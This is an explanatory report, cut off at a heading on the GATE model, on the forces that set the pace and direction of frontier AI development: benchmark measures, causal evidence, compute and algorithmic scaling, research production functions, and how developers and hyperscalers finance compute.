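# What drives the pace and direction of frontier AI development: investment, competition, regulation and norms

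## What pace and direction mean, and what it takes to show a cause

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the small group of companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have traded the lead in recent years, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers some way behind. How fast these companies ought to move is a political question, but it is partly a factual one about what speeds them up or slows them down, and what would change that.

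Pace means how fast the capability of the best systems rises. Direction means which capabilities, uses and safeguards developers work on. Either can change without the other. For example, a company can move researchers from chatbots to robots without producing better models any faster. A delay is also different from a slowdown. If a rule holds every new system back by three months, the frontier stays three months behind where it would have been, but after the initial delay it rises as fast as before.

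### From money to a released system

A frontier developer starts with money from investors, a parent company or customers. Much of it goes on compute, which is the computing power supplied by chips in large data centres, and on the electricity to run them. Some pays researchers and engineers. The staff use some of the compute for experiments, which are trial runs of new methods, and some for training runs, in which a model learns from data at full scale. The rest serves customers. Successful experiments yield algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute. The company tests the finished model and decides whether to release it, and the model's sales and reputation help to raise the next round of money. This cycle is slow because a data centre can take years from contract to operation, so a new model reflects spending decisions made well before its release.

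Competition affects this loop at several points. When a rival releases a strong model, a company's backers may spend more, its staff may leave for the rival, and it may be tempted to cut testing short. Regulation affects the physical inputs (export controls limit the sale of advanced chips abroad, and planning law can delay a data centre), the data that developers may train on, and the conditions of release. Norms, the shared expectations about what a responsible developer does, operate mostly inside the company, where they influence which experiments researchers will agree to run and whether a finished model is released.

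Metaculus, a forecasting platform, made an early tree diagram of the inputs that set the "pace and direction" of AI progress. Its three main branches are compute, algorithms and data. Compute divides into economics (supply and demand) and how well a training job spreads over many chips. Algorithms divide into talent and insight. Regulation appears in three places, as export restrictions under the supply of compute, as immigration rules under the supply of talent, and as an unfilled entry under data.

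The tree works well as a checklist, but it is not yet a causal model. It has no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether 10% more compute matters more than 10% more researchers, a question Metaculus invited its users to work on. It also has no links between branches, so it cannot show that export restrictions might push a developer short of chips to find more efficient algorithms. It leaves out feedback from progress to investment, and it has no branches for norms or for rivalry between developers.

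### Two measures of pace

Any estimate of what changes the pace needs a measure of it. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, serve badly over long periods because models reach the top of the scale within one to three years, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out. Its remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which stitches many benchmarks into one scale. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and in outline predicts the model's score as

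score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the overlapping results. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, five points above the previous high of GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's trend data, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 for models without that feature. Small gains mean little because the scores are uncertain. When Claude Fable 5 set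 a record of 162.5 in June 2026, its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, which comfortably included the score of the model it displaced.

The index shares the faults of the benchmark scores it combines. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, some scores come from the developers' own reports, and a highly specialised model may score low. In November 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, recommends because its uncertainty estimates are better justified. It allows statements such as a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Within days Tim H (2026) pointed out, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the results depend on how the analyst handles perfect scores. The curve above approaches 100% without reaching it, so the analyst has to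 replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters most for the strongest models, which get perfect scores most often.

The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same set, and finds the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. The measure is appealing because anyone can understand its unit, and the resulting graph has been widely shared. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

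The length of the tasks that frontier models can complete, known as their time horizon, has lately doubled about every four months. At 80% success, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Epoch's index shows a similar pace. When it launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely largely on tasks that a computer can mark.

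METR has had trouble keeping its tasks ahead of the models. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skips some models and adds others late because METR lacks staff. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential trend continued on checkable work, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

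How far either number applies to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with what Google and OpenAI have published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a gap of three to four times remains. Hong (2026) gives similar evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

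A constant gap would matter little for the study of pace, since the slope would stay the same, but a widening gap would mean that the benchmarks overstate the speed. Naam argues that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and denies that any measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better". If he is right, scores can rank models, but claims that progress has doubled in speed depend on which measure is used. It is sensible to trust a change of pace more when it appears on several measures built in different ways.

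### Why direction has no single measure

The direction of AI development has several parts, which can't be measured in a common unit. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes one week in November 2026. Anthropic's new general model took first place in a ranking, and Meta released a very cheap model for repetitive tasks. OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines. No index can measure whether these events moved AI toward safety, industry or cheap office work.

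Direction can be partly measured. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index, so a model at 160 in mathematics and 155 overall leans toward mathematics. These indices don't cover robots or safeguards, where the evidence has to come from how developers allocate compute and staff, what they charge, and whom they give access to. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, which has tilted gains toward coding and mathematics. Benchmarks are also easiest to build in those two fields, so measured pace largely reflects progress in them.

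### Pushes and limits

Explanations of the pace of AI development fall into two groups. Accelerant models attribute the pace to what pushes development forward, such as money, rivalry or AI's help with research. Constraint models attribute it to whichever limit is holding development back, which may be chips, electricity, capital, rules or norms.

A developer that owns chips drawing 1,000 megawatts but has a 600-megawatt grid connection can run only 600 megawatts' worth of them. Spending more on chips adds no usable capacity until more power arrives, because usable capacity is limited by whichever is smaller, chips or power. If the connection grows to 1,200 megawatts, chips become the limit and spending more on them adds capacity. In a typical accelerant model, by contrast, the inputs multiply one another, so extra money always buys some progress.

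Someone who studied only the first period would conclude that investment has no effect, and someone who studied only the second would conclude the same about electricity. The effect of a policy also depends on the period, since a legal cap of 700 megawatts changes nothing in the first but removes 300 megawatts in the second. Power limits also loosen over time, because a developer with enough money can install its own generators. Whether power counts as a constraint therefore depends on whether the question is about next year or the next decade.

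### Why a cause is hard to establish

A claim that investment, rivalry or a rule changed the pace of AI development is a claim about what would have happened if that one cause had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody observes that alternative. Analysts observe spending, rivalry and capability all rising together, and any two series that rise together will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

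Timing alone doesn't establish what caused AI progress to speed up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the ECI frontier grew 90% faster from April 2024 and METR's time horizon 40% faster from October, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the first reasoning model came out in September, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. The break date may be imprecise, or something else may have started the acceleration. Growth in computing capacity doesn't seem to match the timing any better. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and only about 2.5-fold a year since. Capability therefore sped up while the growth of new capacity slowed. A delay between installing chips and training better models could explain the mismatch, but an analyst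 who is free to choose the length of the delay can make almost any two trends match.

Progress in AI, or the expectation of it, also affects investment and regulation. Investors fund the progress they expect, so if they forecast well, heavy spending will precede capable models even where the spending added little. Legislators write rules in response to progress, so a simple comparison would show the most rules where AI is moving fastest, even if the rules did nothing to speed it up.

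Causes are even harder to show because there are few frontier developers and they react to one another. Suppose one developer pauses for two months and its closest rival responds by bringing its own release forward by one month. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the pause caused a three-month delay, even though the date at which any developer first reaches that level of capability may not have changed at all.

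Finally, much of the evidence is secret. According to commentary collected in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's 2026 study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic appeared with key findings redacted, and the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI itself, but by Naam's account, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders don't have the data to settle the disagreement.

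### What kinds of evidence there are

The cleanest remedy is a randomised experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the model is a credible cause of the difference. But the result covers only one task in a small pilot. Researchers also cannot assign laws or rivals to companies at random, so they fall back on weaker methods.

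Growth accounting divides the growth of an output among its inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat AI progress *Y* as the product of computing capital *K*, researchers *L* and a residual *A*:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

The exponent α is an elasticity, the percentage rise in output when computing capital rises by 1%. The paper sets it at 0.20 because research organisations pay about 80% of their value added to staff. Doubling compute with the same researchers then raises output by only 15%, so compute that doubles every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten years. Papers and patents did double about every ten years, but machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three, so whether compute explains the growth in output depends on the measure chosen. The paper also assumes that AI takes a constant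 share of all computing, which its authors doubt, and it has only a few decades of annual data. More generally, growth accounting cannot show why an input grew, so if rivalry drives up investment, its effect is counted under capital.

Natural experiments come closer to showing a cause. They use an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a sudden rule that affects some firms but not similar ones. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those reasons are unrelated to the outcome, and it applies only to the firms and period studied. Market reactions provide faster evidence. If share prices jump within hours of an unexpected announcement, the jump shows how investors expect the announcement to affect profits. But expected profits do not measure capability, and investors can be wrong. Historical analogies, such as nuclear weapons or genetic engineering,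 can show that a mechanism has operated before and under what conditions. They cannot show how strong the mechanism is in AI, and it is easy to pick the cases that suit the argument.

When economists can't run an experiment, they can simulate the counterfactual with a calibrated model, whose equations take their numbers from data. Such a model can fail because its inputs are wrong or because its equations are. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) reran the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts with the energy prices and interest rates that actually occurred, and the models still underestimated the surge. Bad inputs explained only part of the error, because the equations also understated how strongly large shocks passed through the economy. A model can also be right about which forces matter but wrong about timing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report combined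 growth in compute with algorithmic progress to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with the right structure but judges its central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late.

Expert forecasts draw on knowledge that is not in any dataset, including some from inside the companies. Experts can also make conditional forecasts, giving one probability of an outcome if a rule passes and another if it does not. The difference between the two is not necessarily the effect of the rule, because a world in which the rule passes probably differs in other ways too. For example, it may have just had a serious accident.

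## How money becomes computing power and better models

Economists and forecasters have tried to quantify each step between a developer's spending and a better model. Their estimates are fairly good for the purchase of computing power but much weaker for research.

### From dollars to training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training one model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. More money and cheaper computation together give

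3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

which is close to the measured growth and well inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of four to six. The match is only approximate, because the figures cover different periods.

Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplying this in as a third factor would be a mistake and would give growth of 7.3 times a year. Epoch AI amortises hardware costs, which means that it charges a run for the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up. A run that takes twice as long on the same chips therefore already costs about twice as much. To see what longer runs contribute, one has to take them out of spending. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives 2.5, the yearly growth in spending per day of training, and the calculation becomes

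2.5 (spending per day) × 1.4 (days) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2.

On a logarithmic scale, which lets the factors be added, higher spending per day accounts for a little over half of the growth in training compute, cheaper computation for about a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. Epoch AI has also broken down the growth by hardware instead of spending. In data from 2018 on, the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Most of the growth again came from using more hardware for longer.

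Longer training runs will probably soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. To have a model ready by a given date, a developer must start a longer run earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run of *T* years is proportional to T · e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates yearly progress at threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. That makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same limit Epoch AI reports. It expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow only 3.7-fold a year unless spending per day grew faster.

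Performance per dollar rises unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. It also depends on the buyer. Nvidia's prices include a large margin, whereas Google pays close to production cost for the chips it designs. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Google got about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers got from the GB300. If chips run short and prices rise, some of the extra spending will go to the supplier's profits instead of more compute.

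The supply of chips sets a further limit. New chip capacity is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power tied up by a frontier training run is growing about 3.6-fold, after adjusting for runs getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so they can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share. They seem to be doing so. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. How long such growth can last will depend on revenue, credit and electricity, but even with unlimited money, frontier developers cannot outgrow the chip supply indefinitely.

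All these training compute figures are for final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Final runs are therefore a small part of the compute budget, though the best-measured one, and using them to represent the whole assumes that the two grow together.

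### From compute to capability

Scaling laws link the compute that goes into training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In the usual form,

L = L₀ + a · C^(−b),

where *C* is training compute, *L₀* is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and *b* determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated *b* at 0.093 for small models of modern design. At that value, doubling compute removes only 6% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had put *b* at 0.154 in 2022, using different data, which lowers the requirement to a factor of about 90. On either estimate, each further step of the same proportion multiplies the bill again.

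The law holds only if the developer divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size faster than the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns) on about 3.2 times as much text. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models, for which the mistake made little difference.

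Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people buy models for other capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how compute affects METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It uses two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with essentially the same methods, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. The horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, which means that doubling compute with methods unchanged lengthens it by about 37%. A single slope fitted both families well, but the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models. The Qwen horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones.

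If this slope applies to frontier models, fivefold annual growth in training compute would double the time horizon about once a year. But the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently every four months. The rest of the improvement would then have to come from better methods, or from compute that the training figures leave out, such as the extra computation a reasoning model uses to answer a question.

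### Research as production

Better methods come from research, which uses both people and compute. The formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used, in which the two inputs multiply each other, is a special case of a more general one:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *F* is research output, *K* is research compute, *L* is researchers' labour and γ is the weight of compute. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%.

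Suppose both inputs have equal weight and the laboratory starts with one unit of each. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to √(K·L), and doubling compute with the same staff multiplies output by √2, or about 1.41. If σ is one third, ρ is −2 and the same doubling multiplies output by (½ · 2^(−2) + ½)^(−1/2), or about 1.26. If σ is zero, the laboratory must use the inputs in fixed proportions, as when each experiment needs one person to supervise it, and the extra compute doesn't raise output. The table also shows a hundredfold increase and a fourth value of σ, 2.58, which comes from the laboratory data discussed below.

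| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2× compute | Output with 100× compute | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | none |
| 1/3 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This parameter separates accelerant models from constraint models. When σ is 1 or more, a laboratory can always make more progress by adding whichever input it can get. When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling, and at one third no amount of compute can raise the output of a fixed staff by more than 41%. Fixed compute limits the gains from a rapidly growing supply of labour in the same way, which is why σ matters so much if AI systems take over research work. A laboratory that changes its mix of inputs only slightly will learn little about σ, because with balanced inputs, 10% more compute raises output by about 5% whether σ is 1 or one third.

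Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. This gave an estimate of 2.58, meaning that compute replaces people easily.

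The second version counts only experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The number of these experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Training runs have grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. Companies still devoted a rising share of their budgets to experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with researchers. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research uses compute and labor in fixed proportions.

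The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio is different but constant, the estimates are unaffected, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. If the true ratio changes, both estimates would be biased. The second would be biased most, because a fixed ratio of research to training compute implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit is no reason to prefer it.

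Later theory has left the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future work. The answer depends largely on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale. The history of algorithms offers some evidence on this.

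### Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared hundreds of language models built over the previous decade. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. They measured this progress as a function of time. Taken at face value, this implies that methods would keep improving at the same rate even if compute were frozen.

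Gundlach and colleagues, who share an author with that study, tried to rebuild the total from individual inventions. They altered the components of a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two in compute. They also compared the full model, a transformer that processes a whole passage in parallel, with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. All the changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after they added published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100.

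Most of the missing progress appeared when they varied the scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. If loss above the floor falls as C^(−b₁) for the old design and as C^(−b₂) for the new one, the new design's saving in compute is proportional to

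C^(1 − b₁/b₂),

which grows with *C* whenever b₂ is larger than b₁. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. The better division between model size and text, whose value also rises with scale, added 3.7, and all other inventions about 2.6. The product is roughly 3,400, of which the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale. This still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or a long tail of small inventions might explain.

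The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that grow along the historical trend in compute and share one further improvement, worth a constant factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it doesn't rise at all, because the series adds no new inventions. A growing compute budget can therefore produce years of measured progress from one old invention.

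These findings are less certain for today's frontier models. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers and put far less effort into scaling LSTMs, so the true gap between the two may be smaller. The two scale-dependent changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. The study ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

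Progress in methods could depend on compute in two ways. First, an invention may help more when its user has a larger compute budget, and the scaling experiments support this. Second, discovering inventions may also require large amounts of compute, though the evidence for this is indirect. An improvement that helps only at scale looks unimpressive in a small trial, so a laboratory that cannot run large experiments may overlook it. This fits Whitfill and Wu's second version better than their first. However, researchers may have favoured methods that suit large compute budgets because they expected those budgets to grow. If compute had been frozen, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale and found more of them than the historical record suggests.

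When a method's benefit depends on scale, the same published method is worth more to OpenAI than to a university group. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this scale-dependence as a higher exponent in the scaling law, which multiplies the value of a large budget by more than that of a small one.

### What slower compute growth would cost

Whitfill and colleagues used these relationships to forecast what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

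Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of algorithms, which multiplies the value of training compute. *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The positive parameter β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures the return to more experiments. If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Suppose also that training and experimental compute grow together, and that *F* is a power law with exponent ε, the 0.45 found in the Llama and Qwen models. Then

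growth of the horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's compute and the horizon of its AI models rose at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so doubling all research and development compute eventually about doubles the horizon in the model. If methods stayed the same, doubling training compute would lengthen the horizon by only 37%. In the model, the difference comes from discoveries that the extra compute makes possible.

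One forecast combines OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, with the assumption that chips will keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Compute would then grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone then one year away would take two years, and one four years away would take eight.

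Whitfill and colleagues varied two of these assumptions. When they let the benefit of compute flatten at large scale, for which the Llama and Qwen data give some evidence, the delay in models completing week-long tasks with 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. When they added researchers as a second input, with σ = 1 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

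Compute growth would matter less if algorithmic progress did not depend on it. Their data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. If that pace held whatever happened to compute, halving the growth of training compute from its trend of fivefold a year would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about 28%. METR's researchers took a position between these cases in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

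The forecast's main weakness is that its central version gives researchers no role. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore assumes that AI systems could not supply enough research labour to keep progress going while compute stagnates. The version with researchers still has this problem because it counts only human staff.

Events since 2025 also fit the proportional rule poorly. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, so its growth rate rose by about three quarters. Under the rule, compute growth should have sped up by as much, but the training compute of frontier models stayed on its fivefold trend and growth in new chip capacity slowed. Spending on experiments and reinforcement learning may have grown faster than either, but there is too little public data to show it. A faster trend would also shorten the forecast delays, because models would pass more of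 the milestones before the projected slowdown in 2028.

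## What decides how much is invested

AI developers and their backers choose how much compute to buy based on what they expect AI to earn, the cost of finance and how much hardware suppliers can deliver. Forecasts of AI progress often take growth in compute as given, rather than as a result of these choices.

### The revenue loop

Revenue from one model helps pay for the compute behind the next. Spending on compute keeps growing as long as each dollar spent brings in more than a dollar for the next round, whether from customers or from investors who expect revenue later.

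The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws these figures from the original filing, with its own estimate in the last row:

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
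|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Cost of serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic's customers now pay far more than it costs to serve them, and most of its compute goes into future models. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year gives a misleading picture of the business. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because Anthropic's value rose. The operating loss was only $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

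Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell in the third. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand exceeded what it had ordered, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The ratio therefore partly depends on how well Anthropic predicted demand a year or more earlier. Revenue affects how much compute a company buys, but compute also limits revenue, because a company without enough of it has to turn customers away.

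Expected revenue matters at least as much as current revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Investors have mostly paid for compute that the company has yet to receive. Their expectations can change quickly. In October, Reuters reported that some unnamed current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts because it has filed only confidentially and has put off its listing until 2027.

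### Who pays for the data centres

Developers rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion over the full year.

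Until recently these companies could pay for this out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $144 billion more cash than the companies invested. A year later the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, because investment had nearly doubled to $497 billion while operating cash grew by 24%. Alphabet and Meta had also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. The companies have to fund further growth in spending from higher earnings, cash reserves or outside investors, so it now depends more on the mood of lenders and shareholders.

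Borrowing has already risen sharply. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months. The Brussels Times puts hyperscalers' bond sales this year above $350 billion. The two figures probably cover different companies or kinds of debt.

Developers' commitments are larger still. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of spending commitments, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months and $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. The payments due from late 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about 70%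 just to cover these payments. It grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so the commitments look reckless only if growth slows a great deal.

Suppliers and customers also finance one another. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with over $20 billion of computing capacity. Such deals get data centres built sooner, but they mean that a loss of confidence in one company also harms those that sell to it or rely on its funding.

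### Investment as a choice in the GATE model

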